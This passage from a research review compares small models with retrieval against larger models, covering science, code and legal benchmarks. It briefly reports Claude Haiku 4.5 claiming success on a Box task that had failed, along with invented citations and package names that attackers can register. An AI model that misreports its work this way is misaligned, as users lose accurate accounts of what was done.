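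For someone who relies on the answers, accuracy matters more, so this result favours the view that retrieval needs a capable model. But accuracy gains do not always grow with model size. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the gain on MMLU shrank from 11.9 percentage points for the smallest model to 5.5 for the largest. A plausible explanation for both results is that very small models cannot use the passages well, somewhat larger ones can, and the largest can already answer many of the questions without them.

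We don't know how far Singh and colleagues' equations apply beyond 3 billion parameters. They used one simple retriever, which searched once with the question as the query and never reranked the results. When they added the correct answer to the query, the retrieved passages helped more on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, but the overall trends did not change. Better search would probably increase the gains from retrieval without removing the effect of model size.

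The heavy use of multiple-choice tests is a more serious limitation for technical work, since an engineer or doctor seldom has a list of options that includes the right answer. The models also had no post-training and could not search again when the first passages were useless. The experiment did not test whether the models would abstain when they lacked an answer, or check whether the passages supported the answers they gave.

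### Lookup memories inside the model

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between parameters and a datastore by giving the model a separate internal memory for facts and common phrases. This memory is made of parameters, but the model uses only a small part of it at a time.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, DeepSeek's version. Engram turns the last two or three tokens into addresses in a large table and fetches the vectors stored there. The model then gives less weight to vectors that do not fit the context. Because of this lookup, the early layers no longer have to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person's name.

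The researchers compared two mixture-of-experts models with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same training data and compute per token. In one, they replaced some of the experts with Engram, a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. This model scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other, and 55.9% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9%. On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about more and less popular subjects, it scored only 0.2 points higher, at 19.4% compared with 19.2%. Engram therefore seems to help mainly by freeing the rest of the model for other work. Tripling the memory raised the PopQA score to 21.2%, but also made the whole model larger.

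Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) targeted rare facts more directly. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they sorted their training documents into a tree of increasingly narrow topics and gave each topic its own block of parameters. To answer a question, the model fetches the matching blocks, which temporarily add about 10% to its size. Only documents on related topics change a block during training, so other text is less likely to overwrite the rare facts in it. When asked for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements that appear least often in the training data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time without the added blocks and 83% with them.

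Pouransari and colleagues also compared the memory with ordinary retrieval on tests that require specific knowledge. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% alone, 49.2% with passages from Wikipedia and 52.4% with the memory. The models with memory had trained for longer, which accounts for some of their lead. Retrieval from DCLM, the collection that Singh and colleagues used, lowered the score to 46.1%. Pouransari and colleagues attribute the drop to DCLM's quality, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 71.6% to 76.4% with passages from DCLM alone. Their larger model or better retriever could explain the difference.

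The two kinds of memory can also work together. A 410-million-parameter model scored 44.5% with Apple's memory, 41.6% with Wikipedia passages and 45.7% with both. An internal memory may therefore reduce how often a model needs to search, but a reader cannot inspect its parameters to find where a drug dose came from.

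## Small models with a literature search against larger models

Unlike Singh and colleagues, several research groups have compared finished models with and without a literature search on scientific questions that require written answers. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, October 2026) did this for inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a capsule of hydrogen fuel until it ignites.

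Fusion scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote 250 questions. Two researchers independently reviewed each question and its answer. When they disagreed, they reworded the question or added context without giving away the answer. About 29% of the questions ask for a qualitative explanation, 26% for a number, 24% for a derivation and 21% for an equation. One of the simpler questions is how much stronger the electrical force is than the gravitational force between two protons 10 microns apart. The distance doesn't affect the answer, because both forces are inversely proportional to its square.

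Each model answered every question three times. Three language models then graded the answers without being told which model had written them. For numerical questions, the value counted for 55% of the score, the method for 20%, units for 15%, and assumptions and uncertainty for 10%. If at least two graders found a critical error, such as a wrong equation or a unit error, the answer scored at most 40 out of 100, even if the final number was right.

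The judges agreed on 60–76% of the scoring points and on 82–88% of the critical errors. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the models being judged, which is a weakness, but all three judges ranked the same three models highest, in the same order. The researchers also checked 30 judgments themselves and agreed with all of them.

To test retrieval, they ran two models with two research agents, URSA and Open Deep Research, that search the literature.

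| Model | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Retrieval closed about half the gap between Gemma 4 and closed-book GPT-5.4. Even with retrieval, Gemma 4 scored about nine points below Nemotron Ultra, the fourth-best closed-book model at 58.3. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 69.2. GPT-5.4's small gains from retrieval were not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between Gemma 4's scores with the two search systems. Radha and colleagues call Gemma 4 the smaller model but give no parameter count for either, so the result can't show how many extra parameters would match the gain from a literature search.

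Gemma 4 improved because it made fewer critical errors. The scoring rule magnifies such gains. An answer that uses the wrong equation cannot score above 40, so a document with the right equation can raise its score by as much as 60 points.

The researchers also tried putting the literature into a model's parameters. They trained a 49-billion-parameter model further on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on a million questions with worked answers, most of them from general mathematics and science. Its score rose by 10.7 points to about 40, a smaller gain than Gemma 4 got from retrieval, though the two models differ and the gains are only roughly comparable. The training was also far more expensive and worsened the answers to 21% of the questions. For example, the original model usually gave the correct rate at which gas particles hit a wall, while the retrained one gave three different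 derivations. Radha and colleagues sensibly recommend testing retrieval before paying for such training.

### An error that documents did not fix

One of the study's harder problems helps to explain why a strong model may gain so little. When a light fluid pushes against a heavy one, small ripples on the boundary between them grow, which can ruin a fusion implosion. The problem describes a ripple with an initial amplitude η₀ of 1 micron and a wavelength λ of 100 microns, and asks for its amplitude after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds. While the ripple is small, its amplitude is

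η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt), where γ = √(Agk) and k = 2π/λ

Here g is the acceleration and A measures the difference in density between the fluids. With the values in the problem, γ is about 1.6 per nanosecond, so the amplitude after 1 nanosecond is about 2.6 microns. After 3.3 nanoseconds the formula gives about 100 microns, as large as the wavelength, but the formula stopped being valid long before that.

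In one of the two solutions that the researchers accept, the ripple grows at a constant speed once its amplitude reaches a tenth of its wavelength. It reaches that point, 10 microns, after 1.86 nanoseconds, when it is growing by about 16 microns per nanosecond. The amplitude after 3.3 nanoseconds is therefore

10 + 16 × (3.3 − 1.86) ≈ 33 microns

which is a third of what the first formula gives. None of the four best models calculated the later value correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the formula no longer applied, while GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra used it without comment.

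Radha and colleagues then tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retrieved or preselected documents in five set-ups. It discussed the limits of the formula better but still did not reach the answer. It succeeded without any references when they reworded the question to say that the growth changes from one form to the other. The model had not recognised that the problem needed a second formula, and a search on the original wording did not show this.

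The same model did much better on a problem about fusing protons with boron. The researchers gave it three references and asked when such a plasma could sustain itself. It derived the conditions, wrote and ran the code, and reported that its reaction rates came within 2.44% of the values it read from a published graph. Here a strong model also added physics that the documents left out, pointing out that the electrons would be relativistic at these temperatures, although the formula in the reference ignores relativity. This is only one example, however, and fusion scientists had to read the dense output closely to check it.

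### Three billion parameters against eight billion

Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, used models of known size, although the bigger one had only 8 billion parameters. Their system, published in April 2026, first decides what kind of search a request needs. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model sorts requests into four kinds:

- For a general question, the system searches passages from 165,000 open-access papers, mostly in computer science and physics.
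- For a summary or a simplified version, it looks for a paper's title in the request and fetches the full text. If it finds no title, it works on the text that the user supplied.
- For a fact about a researcher or paper, such as an h-index, it fills in one of 18 query templates and sends the query to a bibliographic database.

Summaries and simplifications count as separate kinds. Another copy of the small model then writes the answer. The researchers could not test the database route because no suitable benchmark exists.

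The test of general questions used 108 items that require information from several papers. A language model rated each answer's organisation, coverage and relevance from 1 to 5. The citation score combines the share of an answer's citations that are right with the share of the needed citations that the answer includes.

| Model | Quality without retrieval | Quality with retrieval | Citation score with retrieval |
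|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.19 | 3.72 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.32 | 4.04 | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | not tested | 3.98 | 23.9% |

The fine-tuned small model nearly matched the larger one on both measures, but it had trained on examples of this task, unlike the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. The result therefore shows that training can make up for a modest difference in size when both models have the same search.

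Retrieval lowered the quality ratings of both models, especially the small one. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts full of passages make writing harder for small models. The ratings cover qualities such as organisation and relevance but not whether an answer is true, so a fluent answer from memory can score well. Without retrieval, both models had a citation score of zero, which makes their answers much harder to check.

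PubMedQA, a second test, separates reading from recall more clearly. Its questions are about biomedical research and have yes, no or maybe answers. Without documents, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models scored almost the same, at 64.4% and 64.8%. With the abstract of the relevant paper, the smaller model scored 62.4% and the larger one 75.6%. The larger model's advantage therefore came from making better use of the right text, as defenders of scaling would expect.

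When the system had to find the text itself, the scores fell to 49.1% and 45.9%, because a collection of physics and computer science papers contains little about medicine. Using a larger model did not prevent the drop. Fine-tuning helped more, raising the small model's score to 58.0%, but that was still worse than answering without documents.

The system did worst at condensing a paper into one sentence. An older model built for this task scored 44.9 for word overlap with human summaries, while the Llama models scored between 1.2 and 1.3. A gap this large may partly reflect a problem with the output format or the scoring, so it is poor evidence about the effect of model size.

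### OpenScholar

Kelber and colleagues took their training examples and the 108 questions from OpenScholar, the best-known attempt to beat a large model with a small model and a literature search. Researchers at the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OpenScholar in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. Its datastore holds 45 million open-access papers. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), the researchers had first tried giving a model Google results, but the model cited less relevant papers, relied on a single paper or used a random blog post.

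*Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024) describes the system, whose retriever and ranking model were both trained on scientific text. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters drafts an answer and then comments on the draft. If the comments identify a gap, the system searches for more papers and revises the answer. The researchers also used this loop to generate the training examples for the 8-billion-parameter model.

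Researchers tested OpenScholar on nearly 3,000 questions from experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-4o on correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, a literature tool, by 5.5%. PaperQA2 used GPT-4o for searching and writing, so OpenScholar's better search design evidently more than made up for its much smaller model. GPT-4o without search invented 78–90% of its citations, an extreme case of the closed-book failure that Smith and colleagues measured.

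Sixteen scientists compared the systems' answers with answers by other experts, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar, an 8-billion-parameter model with a literature search, to the human ones 51% of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone only 32% of the time. When the researchers connected GPT-4o to OpenScholar's search and revision loop, the figure rose to 70%.

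Length may account for some of these preferences. Answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The *Nature* paper attributes OpenScholar's advantage mainly to broader and deeper coverage, which is easier to achieve in a longer answer. A scientist may well want that coverage, but the comparison does not show that OpenScholar would write a better review than an expert at the same length.

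Asai also reports that the system can cite a paper that only mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. When asked about large models for robots, it cited a model with 307 million parameters, although the largest had 55 billion. It can also cite papers from memory without retrieving them. This weakens Asai's claim that the 8-billion-parameter model stays grounded in real papers "by construction", although readers of the demo can recognise these citations because they have no link. The system also leaves out papers behind paywalls, which is a serious limitation in fields that publish few open-access papers.

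The models in these comparisons were more than a year and a half old when the *Nature* paper appeared. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Llama 3.1 two months later. In May 2026, Turner (2026) objected in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations* that nobody had tested OpenScholar against GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or current commercial research tools. In Turner's experience, the newest models invent far fewer citations. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an 8-billion-parameter model with a search would beat a large model of late 2026, even one without search.

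### Training a small model to search

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tested a successor to OpenScholar against stronger competitors. They trained Qwen3 8B to plan its own searches, read the results and write a report with citations. The four benchmarks included a newer version of OpenScholar's computer science questions and HealthBench, a set of health questions with points deducted for harmful advice.

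| System | Scientific literature | HealthBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with simple retrieval | 40.4 | 16.5 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 61.1 | 31.1 | 51.3 |
| DR Tulu 8B, after training | 88.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 with search, mostly from existing leaderboards | 74.8 | 59.5 | 65.8 |

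The second and third rows are the most useful for judging the effect of model size, because both models had the same tools and neither had trained with them. GPT-5 was only four points ahead on scientific literature but almost 20 points ahead on average. Letting the untrained small model run its own searches raised its literature score but lowered the other three, probably because it had more chances to make mistakes.

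Training then more than doubled the small model's average score. On literature questions, the trained model beat GPT-5 in both set-ups. It cost about $0.002 per query, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's Deep Research. GPT-5 with its better search still scored higher on HealthBench, though that score comes from a sample of 100 questions.

DR Tulu's lead on literature comes partly from the benchmark's scoring, which gives credit for citations. DR Tulu had learned to link each claim to the exact passage, while commercial systems usually gave only a web address. DR Tulu's training questions also included some from OpenScholar's users.

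A hospital or university can run the small 8-billion-parameter model cheaply, but its success also depended on much larger models used in its training. GPT-5 produced the 16,000 example searches for the first stage. In the reinforcement learning that followed, GPT-4.1 compared several of the small model's answers to each question and wrote new grading criteria as the small model improved.

### Why a small model may not use the right passage

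A model can answer wrongly even when the search finds the right text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) measured how often this happens in models not specially trained for retrieval. The main experiment used 1,000 general-knowledge questions and four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered closed-book, without any retrieved text, and Pandey separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

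The models then answered again with passages from an embedding search, and once more with an oracle passage. All passages came from a 2% sample of English Wikipedia. The main results cover only the 756 questions whose answers appeared in a passage in the sample. The smallest model answered only 11 questions correctly without retrieval and none with it. The table gives the other models' results.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
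|---|---|---|---|
| New answers gained with ordinary search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| New answers gained with an oracle passage | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known answers kept with ordinary search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known answers kept with an oracle passage | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Even with an oracle passage, the largest model answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously missed and lost over 40% of the answers it had previously known. Pandey concludes that models of this size mainly need to use passages better, and that better search would help less.

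The scoring makes the failure look worse than it is, because an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. One model got no credit for replying that the capital of Australia is Canberra and adding when the city was chosen, because the reference answer is just "Canberra". Counting such answers as correct raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The same rule may exaggerate the loss of known answers, since a model given a passage may put the right answer in a longer sentence.

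The oracle passages are a bigger problem because Pandey chose them for containing the answer as a string of text, which does not guarantee that they answer the question. A passage can mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying that he wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. Half the questions also require combining facts from more than one article, because they come from HotpotQA. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its failures. Pandey counts these as errors, but the model may have been right to decline in some cases.

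The damage to known answers is harder to attribute to the experimental setup. Telling the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passage only if it helped barely raised its score, from 12.0% under the ordinary instruction to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% with no passage. Four of the models ran in a compressed form that can reduce quality, but Llama 3.1 8B ran uncompressed and also did worse with every kind of search, falling from 24% to about 17%.

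An older experiment shows that even a very small model can use a passage to answer questions. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built 14,837 questions from facts on Wikipedia and paired each with a short passage that a separate model had scored as supporting the fact. Given these passages, Flan-T5-small, with only 60 million parameters, answered 78.1% of the questions correctly. That is more than five times the accuracy of Pandey's largest model, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

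Several differences favour the older result. Its passages were more likely to state the answer, every question asked for one fact, and a long reply counted as correct if it contained the answer. The 78.1% also includes questions that the model could answer closed-book. Flan-T5's training on many language tasks, including answering questions about a text, probably helped. The two experiments suggest that a tiny model can copy a plainly stated fact, while a much larger one can fail when the passage is less direct.

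Even in this easy setting, the smallest model, Flan-T5-small, made errors that larger ones avoided. In one passage, Susanna Wesley was described as the daughter of Mary White and the mother of Charles Wesley. When asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, Flan-T5-small answered "Mary White". It tended to pick a name that appeared near words from the question. With a drug reference, a similar error could lead to a patient getting the dose from the neighbouring line.

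Irrelevant passages could make large models change correct answers to wrong ones, as happened with GPT-3 in Mallen and colleagues' experiment. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush had attended Yale, but it changed its answer to Texas A&M University after the search returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on that campus. In general, retrieval improved the small models most and sometimes made the large ones worse, because the large models had more correct answers that a passage could change.

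Failed searches and failed reading call for different repairs, and a single accuracy score cannot distinguish them. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes measuring the share of the possible benefit that a system achieves:

(S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

S₀ is the score with no documents, S₁ is the score with the relevant evidence on its own, and S is the score of the system being tested. If a model scores 20% with no documents, 80% with the right evidence and 50% with its usual search, the search provides half the possible benefit. The model can evidently use the evidence, so its developer should improve the search. If the model scored only 25% with the right evidence, better search would hardly help.

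Xia tested five models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the models did better with all the documents than with only the passages a search selected, which suggests that the search left out something they needed. But on artificial test questions, the same evidence helped less inside a long text than on its own. Supplying more text therefore makes it less likely that needed evidence is missing, but it also makes the evidence less helpful.

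### When a search pays off

Pandey's measurements can be turned into a rule for when retrieval improves accuracy. Let k be the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own, u the share of the remaining questions that retrieval corrects, and l the share of known answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − k) × u − k × l

The 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Ordinary search corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers but spoiled 51.2% of its correct ones, a net loss of about 3 percentage points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2). Oracle passages corrected 14.6% and spoiled 41.6%, a net gain of about 4 points (0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6). Retrieval helps only if the share of questions the model already answers correctly is below u / (u + l), where u is the percentage of wrong answers corrected and l is the percentage of correct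 answers spoiled. For this model with ordinary search, that threshold is 13.5%.

A model that can already answer 60% of the questions gains from searching only if u is more than one and a half times l. As that share rises, the system needs a better search or a model that is better at ignoring bad passages. A system can also search only for some questions, as Mallen and colleagues' system did for less popular subjects. Maekawa and colleagues decided when to search by counting how often Wikipedia mentions the subject of a question and the kind of fact asked about it, and improved accuracy by up to 10.1%. These counts work for simple facts about people and places, but there is no such count for a fusion scientist's question, so the model itself has to decide whether to search.

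The rule also explains why a literature search can replace many parameters in one task and few in another. A small model that lacks an equation can gain much and lose little from a paper that states it, as Gemma 4 did. If the model instead struggles to choose between two equations, u stays low however good the datastore is. Training can raise u and lower l without adding parameters, and DR Tulu's results suggest that the improvement can be large on the kinds of questions the model trained on. On unfamiliar questions, the evidence still favours giving the search to a larger model.

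## Software documentation: facts that change after training

A programming library is a collection of ready-made functions that other programs can call. Its developers rename, change and remove functions between versions, and making a model larger does not give it information about changes made after its training data ended. Researchers can therefore use libraries to test whether documentation fills this gap, and how much a model's size still matters once it has the documentation.

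Programmers could once count how many values fall into each of several ranges by calling `scipy.histogram(data)` from SciPy, a scientific library for Python. SciPy's developers have since removed the function from that location, and in the update notice they tell programmers to call `numpy.histogram` from a related library instead. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this notice as an example. A model trained on older code may well write the old line, which causes an error in a current installation.

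Running the code is a less decisive test when developers have only deprecated a feature, meaning they advise against using it but may not have removed it yet. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for a smoothed plot in version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a charting library, with the smoothing set to 1.5. The model wrote `bw=1.5`, but that version had deprecated `bw` in favour of two arguments, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Deprecated code often still runs with a warning, so a programmer might have missed the mistake. The researchers' test caught it because it checked for the old argument.

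### Code for a specific version

GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 coding problems based on changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed. In the documentation condition, the model received the three closest matches from a search of 536 documents. In another, a model whose code had failed received the error from a sample test and tried again.

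| Model | Closed-book | With documentation | With an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation raised scores by six to ten points, even though the search found only about half of the relevant documents. The error message helped every model more than documentation did. It also removed the advantage of larger models in the GPT-4.1 family. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, scored 33.8% closed-book but 67.7% after seeing the error, slightly above the full-size model. Some of this gain may come from messages that nearly state the answer, and scores rose more on the sample tests than on the hidden ones.

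The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably encountered them in training. Their closed-book failures therefore show that they often confused versions of a library, not that they lacked the facts. Better initial training did not reliably prevent this, since GPT-4.5 scored 40.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 49.1%.

### Functions newer than the model

Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 changes from library versions released after December 2023. The models' training data was older, so they could not have known about the changes. When the models were given only a short description of the change, 75% of their programs used the new function in some way, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair gives an overall success rate of roughly 32% without the documentation and 62% with it. Models given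 no information about the change would presumably have done worse than 32%, because even the short description usually named the change.

Larger models used the documentation better, but there was little further gain beyond 6.7 billion parameters. Of the 128 functions whose name, arguments or output had changed, DeepSeek-Coder wrote running code for 58 with 1.3 billion parameters, 77 with 6.7 billion and 79 with 33 billion. The largest version ran in a compressed form, which may have lowered its score.

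*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested finding the documentation separately from using it. The benchmark kept only tasks that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed three times without help, so the model's closed-book score is close to zero by design. This left 1,670 tasks on 856 new or changed functions. The model solved 71.4% of them with the exact documentation for the function and 51.0% with documentation from a search. Failed searches explain only part of this gap, because even when the search found the right function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than with the exact documentation alone. Perhaps the search returned only part of the documentation or mixed it with material on other functions.

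The kind of documentation also mattered. The model scored 67.2% with usage examples alone and 43.0% with the function's name and list of arguments. But for functions whose arguments had changed, adding the argument list to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%, since an example may not show the change.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on some of the functions and tested it on others. Without documentation, it still solved at most 2.3% of the tasks. With documentation, fine-tuning raised its score from 71.3% to as much as 85.3%. The training had taught the model to use documentation better, but not the details of functions outside the training set. Larger Qwen models also scored higher with documentation. Still, *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested models with up to 671 billion parameters and found that, when they were given the exact specifications, most failures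 came from calling the functions incorrectly.

### When documentation makes the code worse

An older experiment shows the risk of always searching. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, wrote 622 tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They classed a function as rare if it appeared up to 10 times in a large public collection of code, and as common if it appeared more than 100 times. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's calls that had the correct form.

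| GPT-4o | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Documentation every time | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Documentation when needed | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

The 39-point drop on common functions measures how easily a wrong document misled GPT-4o, because the researchers deliberately set the search to return one document and to pick the right one only half the time. When the search always found the right page, StarCoder2, with only 3 billion parameters, reached 87% across all functions, well above GPT-4o's closed-book score.

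In the selective method, the model first writes a draft. If the function in the draft does not exist, or the model gave any part of its name a probability below 0.8, the system fetches documentation and the model tries again. With GPT-4o, this happened for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. The method recovered the whole loss on common functions and outperformed searching every time on rare ones.

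Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 224 office tasks, which they did by writing and running code in copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage product Box and a fourth service. Box had introduced a feature called Hubs in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Documentation raised scores on Hub tasks by 19 points on average, but on other Box tasks by only 3.4, a gain that could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 32 points on Hub tasks and lost one on the rest.

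Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to set up a research hub. Without documentation, it tried an older Box feature called Collections, got empty responses and reported success anyway. With the documentation, it created the hub and checked its contents.

The correct documentation seldom did much harm, although it lowered Haiku's score on calendar tasks by 12 points. Irrelevant documentation did more harm. On Linear, a project-management service, the average score rose 1.7 points with the right pages but fell 4.0 points with the pages for all four services. That drop is much smaller than GPT-4o's, but Pysklo and colleagues always included the right page and Jain and colleagues often did not, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the models themselves have improved.

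### Invented packages

Models also invent whole libraries. In an example from *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a developer asks a model for code to store passwords safely and gets a program that loads `securehashlib`, a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices that models suggest this name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for people to install it.

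Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in Python, JavaScript and Rust. The share of answers with an invented package ranged from 0.2% to 46%. Some prompts asked for fictional or very obscure technology, so ordinary use should produce fewer invented packages. Larger models invented fewer packages overall, with a correlation of −0.59 between the rate and the logarithm of size. However, this correlation is based on 33 model-language pairs from only 11 models, and the trend was reversed in Meta's Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 invented packages in 15% of answers, and the 70-billion-parameter version in 23%. NVIDIA's retrained version of the larger model did so in only 1.8%. Further training at a fixed size therefore changed the rate more than the increase from 8 to 70 billion parameters did, and it lowered the rate.

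Progress since then has been slow, at least for models without search. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The best model in a comparable study from 2024 had a rate of 3.59%. Claude Haiku 4.5 again did slightly better than the more expensive Sonnet 4.6. All five models invented the same 104 names, which suggests they learned them from similar text. About 1% of all the invented names became real packages within six months, at least one of which contained malware.

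### What running the code can check

A program can look up a package name in the public registry in a fraction of a second, which would catch nearly all the names that models invent. A compiler rejects calls to functions that do not exist, a test shows whether the result is right, and the error message often points to the faulty line. Few other fields have checks like these. Lawyers, for example, get no error message when they cite superseded guidance.

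Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a loop, combine these checks with search. Misra and colleagues tested three models with web search tools, both with and without the ability to run code. Running code improved the results in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with DuckDuckGo rose from 41.7% to 55.3%.

Agents often consult the library itself. *Update from Hell* (2026) recorded how agents handled 203 tasks that involved upgrading a library. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code read documentation or release notes in 79 of them, inspected the installed library's code in 180 and ran tests in 186. The installed code is an unusually good source to retrieve from because it always matches the version in use. Agents' behavior also depended on the program running the model. GPT-5.5 read documentation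 in 18 tasks with one agent program and in 97 with another.

An old release of a software package usually still works, so tests cannot reveal that it is out of date, but it may contain security holes that a newer release has fixed. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to build features, using prompts that named no packages, and checked whether it chose the latest releases. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, Opus wrote version numbers from memory and chose an old one in all 30 runs. For example, it used version 4 of one component when version 7 was out. In 21 runs with Python packages, it never chose an old release, mainly because the installation tool looked up the latest one. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the lookup almost certainly made the difference.

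Having a lookup available is not always enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash twice consulted an outdated index, and once saw the latest release but chose an older one "for predictability". Sharma and colleagues therefore wrote a program that checks each version against the registry and blocks the agent from saving an old one. With it, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first chosen an old one. This check grounds the output more strictly than text pasted into a prompt, which the model can ignore. It can be too strict, since a project sometimes needs an older release for compatibility.

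### Can frequent retraining keep up?

Defenders of scaling can reply that developers now release models so often that the models' knowledge is never very old. Newer training data does help. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the age of the training data was the main reason models recommended deprecated functions.

A new model is already months out of date when it is released. GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, according to Ashik and colleagues, and OpenAI released the model nine months later, in July 2024. The gap grows as long as people use the model. When Pysklo and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Box Hubs had existed for seven months, and most of the nine models still had no information about them from training. A popular library can easily change several times in seven months.

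Retraining also leaves the old text in the training data. Just after a function changes, years of tutorials and programs still use the old form, and only a few pages describe the new one. A model trained on both can still produce the wrong one, as the GitChameleon results show. A programmer who maintains an older system may need the old form, so the right answer depends on which version that system has installed. A company's private library never enters the public training data, however often developers retrain their models.

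## Legal research tools against a general chatbot

When a court overturns a legal rule, the old opinion stays in legal databases with its wording unchanged. American lawyers therefore pay for research services that collect court decisions and flag the ones that are no longer valid. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated this market. In late 2023 both began selling AI tools that answer questions from their databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

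For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 by putting the same questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 without search. Thomson Reuters owns both the Westlaw tool and Ask Practical Law AI, but the latter searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. The researchers registered their questions publicly before the test, so they could not select those the tools got wrong. Thomson Reuters refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they had released their first results.

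### The 2024 test

Of the 202 questions, 80 concerned general law, such as the four factors that decide whether copying a work is fair use. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or the date. One of these asked whether private litigants in the Eighth Circuit, the area of one federal appeals court, can sue under a section of the Voting Rights Act. Another 30 asked for a simple fact about a case, such as who wrote the opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

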